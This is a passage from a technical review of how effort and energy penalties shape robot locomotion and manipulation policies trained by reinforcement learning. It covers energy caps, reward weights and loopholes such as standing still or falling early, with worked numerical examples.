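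To choose the cap, the team started from the roughly 100 joules that the robot used under ordinary training. They tried five caps spaced 20 joules apart, and 60 joules was the lowest at which the robot learned to stay upright for nearly the whole episode within 1,500 rounds of training. A finer search could find stable policies at about 50 joules. The multiplier's step size mattered little, since energy use settled near the cap with values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

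On the real robot, the team compared the capped policy with model predictive control and with a policy trained with a fixed penalty. Each figure summarizes ten runs of ten seconds. The costs of transport are calculated from the average power, speed and weight.

| Controller | Speed | Motor power | Mechanical cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 0.124 m/s | 9.12 ± 5.00 W | 1.56 |
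| Fixed energy penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.91 ± 1.82 W | 0.66 |
| Energy cap | 0.122 m/s | 1.75 ± 0.85 W | 0.30 |

The capped policy used 55 percent less power than the penalized one and 81 percent less than model predictive control. Model predictive control thus used 5.2 times as much power as the capped policy, although Huang and colleagues write "approximately 6". The spreads are wide, and those of the two learned policies overlap. The team selected runs with similar speeds from a larger set, so the results may not represent every run. The power figures include only mechanical motor power, so savings in battery power could be quite different.

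In simulation, the saving over the fixed penalty was smaller, at 25 to 45 percent depending on the simulator and speed. The cap also did not hold strictly outside the training simulator. In a different simulator, a policy capped at 3.3 watts for walking at 0.2 meters per second used 3.5 watts.

### Straighter knees and lighter steps

With the energy cap, BRUCE walked with straighter knees and less knee torque than with either alternative. Its body also moved up and down less, and more slowly. Huang and colleagues conclude from the lower knee torque that it stepped more lightly, but they couldn't measure this directly because the feet have no precise force sensors. Both learned policies received the same reward for body height, so that reward alone can't explain why the capped policy's knees were straighter.

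BRUCE did not learn to land on its heel and roll onto its toes, as people do. The team argues that this would take more control effort with BRUCE's hardware and require it to lift its legs higher. The heel-to-toe gait that saves people energy may therefore waste it in a robot.

When Huang and colleagues kept the energy cap but removed the symmetry limit, the robot's walking looked unnatural, though they show this only on video. When they instead kept both and added limits on collisions between body parts, foot speed at contact and foot clearance, the robot fell much earlier. Similar limits had worked on four-legged robots.

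Saving energy did not make BRUCE noticeably easier to push over. In a simulator, the team pushed the robot's body from eight directions just before it lifted its left or right foot. For each direction, they recorded the largest force it could withstand before lifting each foot and used the smaller of the two. The capped policy withstood about as much force as the penalized policy and more than model predictive control in every direction, especially from the front and back. It had trained with pushes lasting a thousandth of a second but also coped with longer ones. These tests measure whether the robot stays upright, not how hard it would hit someone if it fell.

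### When effort means muscle activation

Muscles use energy differently from motors. A muscle can only pull, so each joint needs muscles on opposite sides. It also can't send braking energy back to a battery, as some motors can. Researchers who simulate muscles therefore often measure effort by metabolic rate, which is the chemical energy used per second. Others use activation, a number that runs from 0 for a relaxed muscle to 1 for a fully active one. A common cost based on activation is

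$$J = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \sum_i w_i\, a_i^{\,p}\, dt$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of muscle $i$, $w_i$ is its weight in the sum, and the exponent $p$ determines how heavily the cost penalizes concentrated effort.

Suppose a task needs a total activation of 0.8 from two equal muscles. With $p = 1$, the penalty is 0.8 whether one muscle does all the work or they share it. With $p = 3$, it is 0.51 if one muscle does all the work and 0.13 if they share it equally. A high exponent therefore spreads the work, which delays fatigue in the most active muscle. The penalty is closer to energy use when the exponent is low and each muscle is weighted by its volume, because large muscles use more energy at the same activation.

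Ackermann and van den Bogert (2010), in *Optimality principles for model-based prediction of human gait*, compared such penalties in a two-dimensional model of human walking. When the penalties resembled energy use, the model avoided bending the knee of the supporting leg. When they resembled fatigue, the supporting knee bent, as it does in humans. They concluded that avoiding fatigue may be one of the main principles behind human walking. BRUCE's straighter knees are therefore evidence that it uses less energy, but not necessarily that it walks more like a human.

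Researchers also have to choose a penalty weight when training muscle models. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations in High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Models*, trained models with up to 90 muscles. The training program raised the weight on effort while the model performed well and lowered it when performance dropped, much as a multiplier does when training requires a minimum level of success. The reward also discouraged hard footfalls and strain at the joint limits, so effort was not the only influence on the gait.

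### Learning to walk with tilted gravity

Temporary help may also affect how much energy a robot uses afterward. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) bases its method on passive walkers, machines that walk down gentle slopes without motors. Gravity replaces the energy they lose at each step.

A simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 driven joints and a mass of 33 kilograms, was trained to walk with three temporary aids. Early in training, gravity tilted forward by 5 degrees while the floor stayed flat, which pulled the robot forward with a force of about 29 newtons. The early reward also penalized driving work but not braking, and it favored any forward speed within a wide band. All three aids then faded out, and the last 44 percent of training ran without them. A very small penalty on absolute joint power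 applied throughout.

The table shows the mechanical cost of transport on level ground after training, averaged over five training runs.

| Temporary aids | At 0.5 m/s | At 1 m/s | At 1.5 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.579 |
| Speed band and tilt | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| Speed band and work penalty | 0.426 | 0.422 | 0.455 | 0.510 |
| All three | 0.416 | 0.405 | 0.436 | 0.491 |

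The full method lowered the cost by between 6.8 percent at the lowest speed and 15.2 percent at the highest, and the robot followed speed commands about equally well. More than half of the reduction remained without the tilt, so the temporary work penalty seems to have mattered more. At 1 meter per second, driving work fell by 13.3 percent and braking work barely changed. The energy balance of a stride implies that mechanical losses fell by about a fifth.

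When Choi and colleagues used the tilt and the work penalty without the speed band, the robot either moved forward mainly on one leg or used much more energy to walk. With the band, it began stepping after about 1,700 to 2,600 updates, compared with about 7,000 under ordinary training. The tilt did not make stepping begin any earlier.

Too much help from the tilt was harmful. One of three training runs failed with a tilt of 8 degrees. Keeping a 5-degree tilt throughout training increased the energy used to walk on level ground at every speed, and doubled it at 2 meters per second.

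### Does low effort explain arm swing?

People usually swing each arm forward with the opposite leg. *Human-like arm swing strategies in ES–SAC humanoid gait* (Ayyıldız and Polat, 2026) cites experiments by Collins and colleagues (2009) in which people used about 12 percent more metabolic energy to walk when they held their arms still, and up to 26 percent more when they swung each arm with the leg on the same side.

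Ayyıldız and Polat tested the same three patterns on a simulated humanoid with six driven leg joints and two driven shoulders. The reward encouraged the two swing patterns, and the simulator locked the arms for the third. The penalty on power was the same for all three. They trained five policies for each pattern on flat ground, then tested them on flat and uneven ground.

| Arm pattern | Speed, flat | Energy per meter, flat | Speed, uneven | Energy per meter, uneven |
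|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the opposite leg | 1.54 m/s | 546 J | 1.59 m/s | 482 J |
| With the same-side leg | 1.62 m/s | 557 J | 1.66 m/s | 554 J |
| Arms locked | 1.01 m/s | 534 J | 1.06 m/s | 491 J |

Swinging the arms with the same-side legs took 2 percent more mechanical energy per meter on flat ground and 15 percent more on uneven ground, where results varied widely. However, the robot walked slightly faster this way and needed less torque for its speed. With locked arms, it used the least energy per meter on flat ground but walked about a third more slowly, so this doesn't show that holding the arms still saves energy.

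On uneven ground, the robot deviated sideways from a straight line by an average of 0.45 meters with the human pattern and 0.28 meters with the same-side pattern. According to the abstract, however, tracking was better with the human pattern.

The experiment only weakly supports the idea that people swing their arms to save energy, because it measured mechanical energy and its reward imposed the arm movements. A stronger test would leave the arms free, without rewarding any particular swing, and measure which pattern an effort penalty produces.

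### What human motion and body design add

Choi and colleagues also trained policies with 127 recordings of people walking, adapted to the G1's joints. A second neural network learned to distinguish the robot's movements from the recorded ones, and the robot earned a small reward for movements that resembled the recordings. This reward did not measure energy. The table gives the mechanical cost of transport for walking forward. The simulation figures compare the policies at matching speeds.

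| Training | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.564 | 0.581 |
| Temporary aids | 0.543 | 0.555 |
| Human motion | 0.498 | 0.521 |
| Both | 0.459 | 0.436 |

Human motion reduced energy use more than the temporary aids did, but it made the policies less reliable. In simulation, the robot failed to make progress in 16 percent of forward-walking episodes with human motion alone, compared with 5 percent when it also had the aids and almost none without human motion. On the real robot, adding the aids to human motion reduced energy use by 16.3 percent. Without human motion, the aids reduced it by 4.5 percent, which is within the variation between trials. The team tested only one policy for each condition, with two to six walks in each direction.

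The human recordings helped the G1 stand more upright and swing its arms more naturally. Without them, it walked with bent knees, possibly because the permanent energy penalty was so weak. At 1 meter per second, the penalty subtracted about 0.003 points per step, while following the speed command earned up to 1 point. BRUCE had a much stricter limit on energy use and learned to walk with straighter knees without any human recordings.

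Human motion also changed how the driving work was divided among the hips, knees and ankles. The knee's share fell from 31 to 17 percent, close to the 14 to 17 percent reported for people. The ankle's share rose from 5 to 11 percent, still far below the 40 to 50 percent or so that human ankles supply. The temporary aids hardly changed these shares, although they reduced the energy used in walking.

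Part of the remaining difference arises because human ankle power includes energy that the tendons store and return, while the G1's figures count only work by its motors. Copying human joint angles doesn't add tendons to the robot, and a stronger penalty can only favor movements that save energy in its existing body. Low effort can explain why a two-legged body walks at low speed and runs at high speed, and why a robot straightens its knees, but symmetry and coordination needed separate guidance in these experiments. The ankle hardware may have to change, and Choi and colleagues suggest using the learned patterns of joint power to decide where a humanoid would benefit from springs.

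## Effort penalties in robot arms and hands

Unlike a walking robot, which repeats its stride hundreds of times, a robot arm often makes one short movement and then holds still, which can take a lot of torque. If a 3-kilogram arm stretches out level, with its center of mass 0.3 meters from the shoulder, the shoulder must supply about 9 newton-meters. If the arm hangs straight down, the shoulder needs to supply none. A torque penalty therefore favors letting the arm hang. A penalty on joint power is zero for both postures, even though holding the arm out heats the motor.

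Gripping also takes torque without movement, and here the task requires it, because a hand that relaxes to save effort drops the cup. Lifting requires a minimum amount of work too. However well the robot moves, it takes about 5 joules to lift one kilogram onto a shelf half a meter higher.

Arm and hand tasks are often judged only as a success or failure at the end. A walking robot that is slightly too slow loses a little reward, but an arm that stops a centimeter short of a light switch may get none. The arm is penalized for effort at every step and may never receive the reward for success.

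### What people minimize when they reach

Neuroscientists have asked since the 1980s which cost would explain how people move their arms. As Muramatsu, Kagawa and Ogihara (2026) note in *Effect of changes in the arm physical parameters*, a person's hand usually travels to a target in a roughly straight line, and its speed follows a bell-shaped curve. The minimum torque-change model of 1989 predicts such reaches by choosing the movement with the lowest value of

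$$C_T = \int_0^T \sum_i \dot{\tau}_i^{\,2}\, dt$$

where $\dot\tau_i$ is the rate at which the torque at joint $i$ changes. This is a cost on unsteady torque, not on effort. An arm that holds a heavy bucket perfectly still has a cost of zero.

A single joint shows the difference. Suppose it has inertia $I$ and must turn through an angle $A$ in time $T$, starting and ending at rest, without gravity or friction. With $x = t/T$ as the fraction of time that has passed, the two costs give these speeds:

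$$\text{least squared torque: } \frac{6A}{T}\,x(1-x) \qquad \text{least torque change: } \frac{30A}{T}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

The first curve is an arch, and the torque has to jump to its highest value, $6IA/T^2$, at the very start. The second is a bell if the torque must also start and end at zero. This smoother reach takes about 43 percent more effort, measured as squared torque. For this simple joint, it is also the minimum-jerk movement, the one with the smallest squared rate of change of acceleration.

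*Direction-dependent arm kinematics reveal optimal integration of gravity cues* reports that models based on effort alone usually fail to reproduce the smoothness of human movement, and it combines absolute joint work with a smoothness term. According to *The Inactivation Principle*, the torque-change model failed to predict how reaches curve once researchers included the torques that hold the arm up against gravity, while a model based on absolute work gave realistic fingertip paths. More recently, Katayama (2025) proposed a "minimum muscle-stress-change" model in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*.

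Optimal feedback control drops the idea of a planned path. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, minimize

$$\text{task error} + \frac{r}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|u_t\|^2$$

where $u_t$ is the command to the muscles at step $t$ and $r$ is a penalty weight. The model predicts that a person's reaches will differ from one attempt to the next, except where a difference would spoil the result. In a companion paper, *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, they simulate two points that must stop at the same place. The points always end up close together, but the meeting place varies widely. Correcting a harmless deviation would take effort, and it would also add error, because the noise in muscles grows with the command.

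As in robots, the weight $r$ can be too large. Todorov and Jordan observe that the best strategy is then "not to move at all". They set $r$ to 0.002 for a simple moving mass and 0.00002 for a model arm that needed much larger commands.

### Why learned commands jump between extremes

Without a cost on commands, a trained policy often switches between full force in one direction and full force in the other. Engineers call this bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain it with a result from control theory. When each command pushes the system in proportion to its size, the best command $a$, between −1 and 1, is the one that maximizes

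$$\beta a - c(a)$$

Here $\beta$ is the future reward from each additional unit of command, and $c(a)$ is the penalty on the command. Without a penalty, full force is best for any positive $\beta$. With a penalty equal to the size of the command, the best command is zero until $\beta$ reaches 1 and full force after that. With a penalty of $a^2$, the best command is $\beta/2$, up to the limit of 1.

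| Benefit per unit, $\beta$ | No cost | Linear cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the benefit $\beta$ is negative, the commands have the same size but the opposite sign. A policy without a cost therefore jumps back and forth at full force near the goal, where $\beta$ keeps changing sign. Only the quadratic cost produces graded commands. For policies that command torque directly, this is a reason to prefer penalizing squared torque over absolute joint power, since power rises in proportion to torque at a given joint speed.

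To see how often policies use extreme forces, Seyde and colleagues restricted them to full force in either direction on eight simulated tasks, including walking, balancing a pole and spinning an object with a finger. With most combinations of task and learning algorithm, these policies did about as well as ordinary ones, which had mostly drifted toward full force too. None of the tasks used a robot arm, and a simulated body can smooth out sudden jumps in force without wearing out its gears.

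Adding penalties for large commands and for changes in commands made a simulated four-legged robot's commands smaller and smoother, but the robot handled disturbances only slightly better and did worse at its original task.

The most important result for arms came from tasks with sparse rewards, where the policy earned reward only once it was performing well. When a penalty on commands was added, ordinary policies on two of these tasks learned to do nothing and earned no reward. Policies restricted to full force still solved both tasks because they could not reduce the penalty and so kept exploring.

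An effort penalty can also teach a robot arm to keep still. Suppose an untrained arm succeeds by accident once in 1,000 attempts, success earns one point, and each attempt incurs an effort penalty of 0.01 points. The arm then loses 0.009 points per attempt on average, so it scores higher by keeping still. The designer can reduce this risk by rewarding progress toward the goal or by adding the penalty later. Reward code in *Text2Touch* (2025), a project on turning objects in a robot hand, sets the penalties to zero until the object is rotating enough.

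### Effort, smoothness and contact force

Penalties on effort, on changes of command and on contact force can all make a robot look gentler, but they measure different things:

| Situation | Squared torque | Joint power | Change of command | Contact force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an empty arm out level | High | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Squeezing an object too hard without moving | High | Zero | Zero | High |
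| Shaking an empty hand | High | High | High | Zero |

A well-known smoothness method is conditioning for action policy smoothness (CAPS), from *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It subtracts two terms from the training objective $J$:

$$J - \lambda_T\, D\big(\pi(s_t), \pi(s_{t+1})\big) - \lambda_S\, D\big(\pi(s_t), \pi(s'_t)\big)$$

The distance $D$ measures how much two commands differ. The first term compares the commands at consecutive moments, and the second compares the commands for a state $s_t$ and a similar state $s'_t$. In a toy problem where the ideal command was equal to the state, ordinary policies learned something close to an on-off switch, while CAPS came much closer to the ideal. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the first term affected smoothness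 much more than the second.

A smoothness penalty can save energy even if it has no energy term. According to *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023), the smoothness method CAPS significantly lowered a drone's power consumption. But CAPS would not discourage an arm from pushing steadily against a wall.

Some designers penalize changes in commands rather than torque or energy. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a hand whose motors pull on cables, and trains it to turn a cube with the torque and energy penalties set to zero. It penalizes command changes because the motors can wind in only a limited length of cable in a twentieth of a second. The reward is one point for each radian the cube turns, and dropping the cube subtracts five points and ends the episode.

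Other papers combine penalties. *Tac2Motion* (2025), on opening lids, separately penalizes abrupt commands and mechanical work. *Generalizing deep reinforcement learning across cable-driven parallel robot configurations with actuator-level policies* (2026), on robots that move a platform with cables, penalizes squared motor current and adds a separate term for commands that exceed the limits on that current. Without the second term, the commands were too noisy for a real robot, but weighting it too heavily made the platform follow its target slightly less accurately.

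A penalty on contact force requires a separate sensor or estimate of that force. *TAC-LOCO* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to carry objects in a gripper that senses touch. Without a penalty on grip force, the robot gripped harder than it needed to. With the penalty, it used 53 percent as much force on average and kept hold of objects about equally well.

The force penalty did not achieve this alone. When the team removed the rewards for preventing slip and keeping the object in place, the average force rose to about twice that of the full design. Without those rewards, the policy learned mainly from drops, and it could not distinguish drops caused by slow slipping from those caused by a jerk of the arm. Average grip force also cannot replace injury limits, and none of these penalties would stop an arm from gently sweeping other objects off a table.

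### Holding and turning an object

Reward functions for robot hands often include two effort penalties. *DexPort* (2026), whose 20-joint hand turns a screwdriver, penalizes squared torque with a weight of 0.1 and the square of total absolute joint power with a weight of 0.01. The torque term penalizes squeezing, and the power term penalizes motion.

The reward for turning the handle rises with speed up to 4 radians per second, where it reaches 24 points. For the effort penalty to cancel that reward, all 20 joints would have to exert about 3.5 newton-meters each. The penalty can therefore influence how the fingers turn the screwdriver, but it is unlikely to stop them. The simulated handle also spins on a fixed hinge, so a weak grip can't drop it.

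In *UniLab* (2026), a 16-joint hand turns a ball that it can drop. The weight on squared torque is the same, but the work term adds the signed joint powers before squaring, so braking in one finger can cancel driving in another.

When the object is free, saving torque can conflict with holding on. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) therefore adds a reward for keeping the grasp secure. It calculates how well the contacts can resist forces and twists in every direction, and compares this quality $Q_t$ with its value $Q^*$ at the start of the attempt:

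$$r_{\text{grasp}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(Q^* - Q_t,\, 0)}{Q^*}\right)^2$$

A 20 percent fall in quality lowers the reward only to 0.96, but a 50 percent fall lowers it to 0.75. The hand can therefore relax a little with almost no loss of reward, but further reductions in effort lower the reward more steeply. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) likewise combines torque and work penalties with a reward for grasp quality.

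*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) rewards a legged robot with an arm for using little power instead of penalizing it for using a lot. The arm's reward is proportional to $\exp(-P_{\text{arm}}/\mu_{\text{arm}})$, where $\mu_{\text{arm}}$ is half the arm's nominal peak power. An arm at rest receives the full reward, and one at nominal peak power receives about 14 percent of it. The legs have a separate term, so their larger power does not outweigh the arm's. Because the reward is never negative, the robot can't increase its total by ending an attempt early, but it can by keeping its arm still.

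### How much effort the penalties save

In *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation*, Otani, Taketsugu and Ukita (2026) tested a work penalty on 12 simulated tabletop tasks. They started with RVT-2, a policy trained on demonstrations to choose the gripper's next position. The simulator could measure the work of a movement but not how a small change in the command would affect that work, so they trained a second network to predict work from the robot's state and the command. They then retrained the policy to imitate the demonstrations while lowering the predicted work.

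The table shows five of the tasks and the average of all 12. Work is absolute joint power summed over time, and it is averaged over successful attempts only.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Work before | Work after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort shapes | 41% | 47% | 260.7 J | 219.5 J |
| Turn tap | 97% | 96% | 126.5 J | 119.9 J |
| Put item in drawer | 96% | 93% | 357.0 J | 348.8 J |
| Stack blocks | 70% | 74% | 403.4 J | 408.2 J |
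| Stack cups | 74% | 72% | 238.9 J | 240.3 J |
| Average of all 12 | 86.2% | 86.9% | 208.8 J | 204.4 J |

Sorting shapes accounts for nearly four fifths of the average saving of 2.1 percent, and the other 11 tasks together saved about 0.5 percent. The robot also failed most often at sorting shapes, so the successful attempts before and after retraining may not have been equally difficult. Because the comparison is with the original policy, the figures include any effect of the additional training itself.

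Success rose on four tasks, fell on four and stayed the same on four. Larger penalty weights reduced success, especially when the robot had to insert something or operate a hinged object, because the policy could lower the predicted work by avoiding firm contact. A weight of 10 reduced work the most, but 5 or 7 was often a safer choice for tasks where success mattered most.

The saving depended on the data used to train the work predictor. Otani and colleagues first removed unusual successes, such as attempts in which the arm got stuck for a while or had to grasp twice. When they left these in, retraining increased the average work to 214.8 joules. A more accurate predictor, which also used the policy's internal signals, saved only about 1 joule. As with Nai and colleagues' power model for the Go1, the training data had to represent the right movements.

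In *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein (2026) trained the seven-joint left arm of a Unitree G1 to reach as if picking apples. The reward included a penalty of 0.00005 times squared torque. Holding 9 newton-meters for a whole three-second attempt would reduce the reward by about one point, compared with a bonus of 700 points for reaching the target.

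In simulation, the policy reached 69.9 percent of 1,000 targets and used 98 joules per success. A minimum-jerk movement reached all of them, using 22 joules each. The comparison favors the planned movement, which received the correct final joint angles, while the policy received only the hand's target position. Measuring how much energy the torque penalty saved would require comparing the policy with one trained without the penalty.

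On the real arm, all 30 reaches ended within 4 centimeters and 8.6 degrees of the target and used an average of 71.5 joules, according to a power model fitted to the arm. Deniz and colleagues attribute the lower energy use than in simulation mainly to easier targets and a softer joint controller, not to the penalty. The durations support the explanation that the targets were easier. Real reaches lasted 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 1.54 in simulation, although average power was higher, at about 132 watts compared with 106. The joint controller can also greatly affect energy use. In a more realistic simulator, the same policy used 231 joules per attempt with the softest setting and 1,025 with the stiffest.

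These savings are far below the 64 percent reduction in "energy usage" that Peri and colleagues report for simulated locomotion. But Peri's group compared their method with training that had no effort penalty, whereas Otani and colleagues started with a policy that already imitated competent movements, so the gap isn't evidence that arms have less energy to save than legs.

There is much less evidence that effort penalties produce natural-looking movement in arms and hands than in legged robots. Fu and colleagues' robot walked when the energy term was included and tapped its feet when it was removed. No arm experiment gives as clear a result, and one suggests the opposite. Deniz and colleagues' policy was penalized for both torque and sudden changes in joint speed, yet its mean squared jerk in simulation was about 65,000 times that of the minimum-jerk movement. In the hand designs, other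 terms may account for much of the orderly motion. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation*, for example, also penalizes the fingers for leaving their starting grasp and the object for drifting.

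## Saving effort by not doing the task properly

The effort measured by the penalty formula falls whenever the motors work less, whether the robot has found a better gait or stopped doing its job. Even if the simulated physics is right, a robot can save effort by standing still, by falling over to end the episode, by doing a weaker version of the task, or by letting its own structure or the ground carry the load. In these cases the training algorithm has usually increased the reward as it was defined. Some fixes change the weight of the effort penalty relative to the task reward, but most add another rule about how the robot should move.

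### Standing still

Fu and colleagues' A1 learned to stand still before it learned to walk, and its reward suggests why. Up to the target speed, the bonus for staying upright and the penalty for speed error add up to 20 times the actual speed $v$. If $P$ is the joint power in watts, and the small penalties for drifting and turning are left out, the reward per step is

$$r = 20\,v - 0.04\,P$$

Moving therefore earns more reward than standing still only if it uses less than 500 joules per meter. The finished trot used about 41, if the paper's figures are in joules. An untrained robot that shuffles along at 0.1 meters per second on 80 watts uses 800, so it would earn more by standing still. It can learn to walk only if some of its attempts use little enough energy to earn more than standing still does.

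If the penalty weight were ten times as high, the limit would be 50 joules per meter. Walking and trotting would still earn more reward than standing, but the bounce, at about 91 joules per meter, would earn less.

Other speed rewards pay a robot that doesn't move at all. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of simulated ANYmals at once with a speed reward proportional to

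$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|v_{\text{target}} - v\|^2}{0.25}\right)$$

Peri and colleagues used the same formula for their Go2. At a target of 0.5 meters per second, a motionless robot still earns 37 percent of the speed reward. It also earns the full reward for turning at the commanded rate, because the command is to go straight. In total, it earns 1.30 of the 2.25 points available per step from these two terms, or 58 percent, while using almost no joint power. At a target of 1 meter per second, it would earn only 2 percent of the speed reward.

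A designer can reduce the reward for standing still by narrowing this curve. This corrects the task reward without adding a rule about the gait, but a very narrow curve gives an untrained robot little extra reward for moving slightly faster.

### Ending the episode early

Suppose a robot earns 1.0 point per step for walking, pays 1.2 points for effort, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Walking forever is then worth

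$$\frac{1.0 - 1.2}{1 - 0.99} = -20$$

If a fall ends the episode, a robot that falls immediately scores zero, so it does better by falling than by staying upright. Even if it takes 50 steps to fall and loses 0.2 points at each step, it loses only about 8 points.

Designers usually end an episode when the robot falls, to discourage falling. In *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching simulated characters from example movements, a character that falls receives zero reward for the rest of the episode. This discourages falling only if the character would otherwise have earned a positive total over that time. If effort penalties would make that total negative, the character gets more reward by falling than by staying up.

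The table compares three repairs for the invented robot. It assumes that standing still earns no task reward and has no metered cost.

| Behavior | No repair | Bonus of 0.3 for staying up | Negative totals count as zero | Effort penalty halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forever | −20 | +10 | 0 | +40 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the survival bonus, walking scores higher than falling, but standing still scores higher than both. The bonus adds the same 30 points to every policy that never falls, so it can't change which of them scores highest. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem because their speed penalty cancels the whole bonus when the robot stands still. Without the bonus, even their finished trot would lose about 1.6 points per step, or roughly 690 points over a full episode after discounting, and the robot would score higher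 by falling.

Halving the penalty is the only one of these repairs that makes walking the best choice. It does not change the task, but it weakens the incentive to save energy.

Training code often counts a negative total reward as zero. Rudin and colleagues don't mention this setting in their paper, but LeggedGym-Ex, a framework based on their published code, turns it on by default, according to its *legged robot config* page. With the setting on, the robot no longer gains by falling, but once the penalty exceeds the task reward, further effort doesn't lower the score. An untrained robot that thrashes hard then scores no worse than one that thrashes a little.

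This clipping can also favor bursts of effort, because it weakens the effort penalty in the steps where effort is highest. Suppose two policies each earn 1.0 point per step for the task. Over two steps, one loses 0.9 points for effort each time, and the other loses 3.0 and then 0.2. Without clipping, the steady policy scores 0.2 in total and the other scores −1.2. Clipping raises the second policy's first step from −2.0 to 0, so its total becomes 0.8. The steady policy still scores 0.2, although it uses far less effort.

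Training also has to distinguish a fall from a time limit. Rudin and colleagues end each episode after 20 seconds even if the robot is walking well. They then add an estimate of the reward the robot would have earned by continuing, so the time limit doesn't count as a failure. This raised the total reward by about 10 to 20 percent.

In tests by Peri and colleagues, a comparison method adapted from PCGrad produced a humanoid that fell while barely using its motors. The method earned almost no reward on any of the four humanoid tasks (standing, walking, running and sitting). Peri and colleagues suspect that it failed because, unlike PEGrad, it doesn't limit the size of the effort step, and a large step can greatly reduce task performance. A limp humanoid also saves torque whether or not its fall ends the episode, so a survival bonus might not have prevented this behavior.

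### Doing a weaker version of the task

Peri and colleagues' simulated dog, which crawled when it was supposed to run, is the simplest case of a badly chosen penalty weight. It earned similar task rewards at weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, although it used different amounts of torque, and it crawled only at 0.1. The designer has to notice the crawling, but can then fix it by lowering the weight, without adding a rule against it.

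Robots can also save effort less visibly, by moving slightly too slowly. The speed reward that Rudin's and Peri's groups use is nearly flat around the target speed. In the Go2's reward, where the speed term is worth up to 1.5 points, the robot loses about 0.015 points for moving 0.05 meters per second too slowly, and about 0.22 points for moving 0.2 meters per second too slowly. Since a small drop below the target speed reduces the reward very little, the best policy is at least a little too slow if slowing down saves any effort.

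Fu and colleagues' reward subtracts the speed error itself, so it has a sharp corner at the target speed. The first 0.1 meters per second below the target lowers the reward as much as the next 0.1. Even a small shortfall therefore raises the total reward only if it saves a good deal of power. Shaping the speed reward this way makes the existing task stricter without adding a new one.

Some of Peri and colleagues' outdoor results may include savings from slow walking. They tested their Go2 policies on concrete and grass, with two trials each. The robot drew about 25 percent less current with PEGrad than with the tuned penalty on concrete, and 8 percent less on grass. But they report that the policy sometimes moved more slowly than commanded on these surfaces, which they attribute to training only on flat ground. The current is averaged over time, so a robot that draws 20 percent less current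 and walks 20 percent more slowly uses the same charge per meter.

### Letting the body or the ground carry the load

Peri and colleagues' policy that stood as tall as it could came from an early experiment. The reward included terms for foot air time, symmetry and smooth movement, but none for body height. Standing tall saved torque but forced the robot to take short, rapid steps, for reasons that a simple leg can illustrate.

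Suppose the thigh and shank are each 20 centimeters long, the foot is directly below the hip, and the leg carries 30 newtons, about a quarter of the A1's weight. If the thigh leans at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, the knee torque is

$$\tau = 30 \times 0.2 \times \sin\theta$$

At 45 degrees, the knee needs 4.2 newton-meters of torque and the hip is 28 centimeters above the ground. At 10 degrees, the hip is at 39 centimeters and the knee needs only 1.0 newton-meter, because the leg's rigid links carry most of the load.

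However, the nearly straight leg can reach only 7 centimeters forward or backward without lowering the hip, compared with 28 centimeters for the bent one. When the robot moves at 0.5 meters per second, the nearly straight leg can keep its foot on the ground for at most about 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the bent leg.

Standing tall with straighter legs reduces motor heat, so the saving was real. The stance was still a failure because the robot also needed room to move its joints, and the reward did not account for this.

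Peri and colleagues used no style reward when they trained the policy that dragged two legs. A limp leg adds nothing to a sum of absolute torques. If the leg presses on the ground with 10 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.6, the working legs must pull with an extra 6 newtons. At 0.5 meters per second, dragging the leg wastes 3 watts. A penalty on joint power would include those 3 watts directly, while a torque penalty includes only the extra torque in the working legs.

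A penalty that combines joint power with motor heat would penalize the robot both for dragging a leg and for holding a posture. This would correct the penalty itself instead of adding a rule about dragging.

### Adding rules about posture and feet

Most designers add rules instead. Rudin and colleagues found that their ANYmal robot always learned to trot, but often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low. They adjusted the weights of their nine reward terms until the policy was fit for the real robot. Cassie, a two-legged robot, learned to walk only after they also rewarded it for standing on one foot.

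A height rule needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. The A1's minimum height keeps the robot from lying down but not from standing too tall. A reward for staying close to one height prevents both, but it also fixes a height that the robot could have learned under the effort penalty, and may rule out the straighter legs that save energy.

Designers often try to make robots lift their feet by rewarding air time. Peri and colleagues' version pays when a foot lands:

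$$\sum_k \left(t_{\text{air},k} - t_{\text{threshold}}\right) \quad \text{for each foot } k \text{ that has just landed}$$

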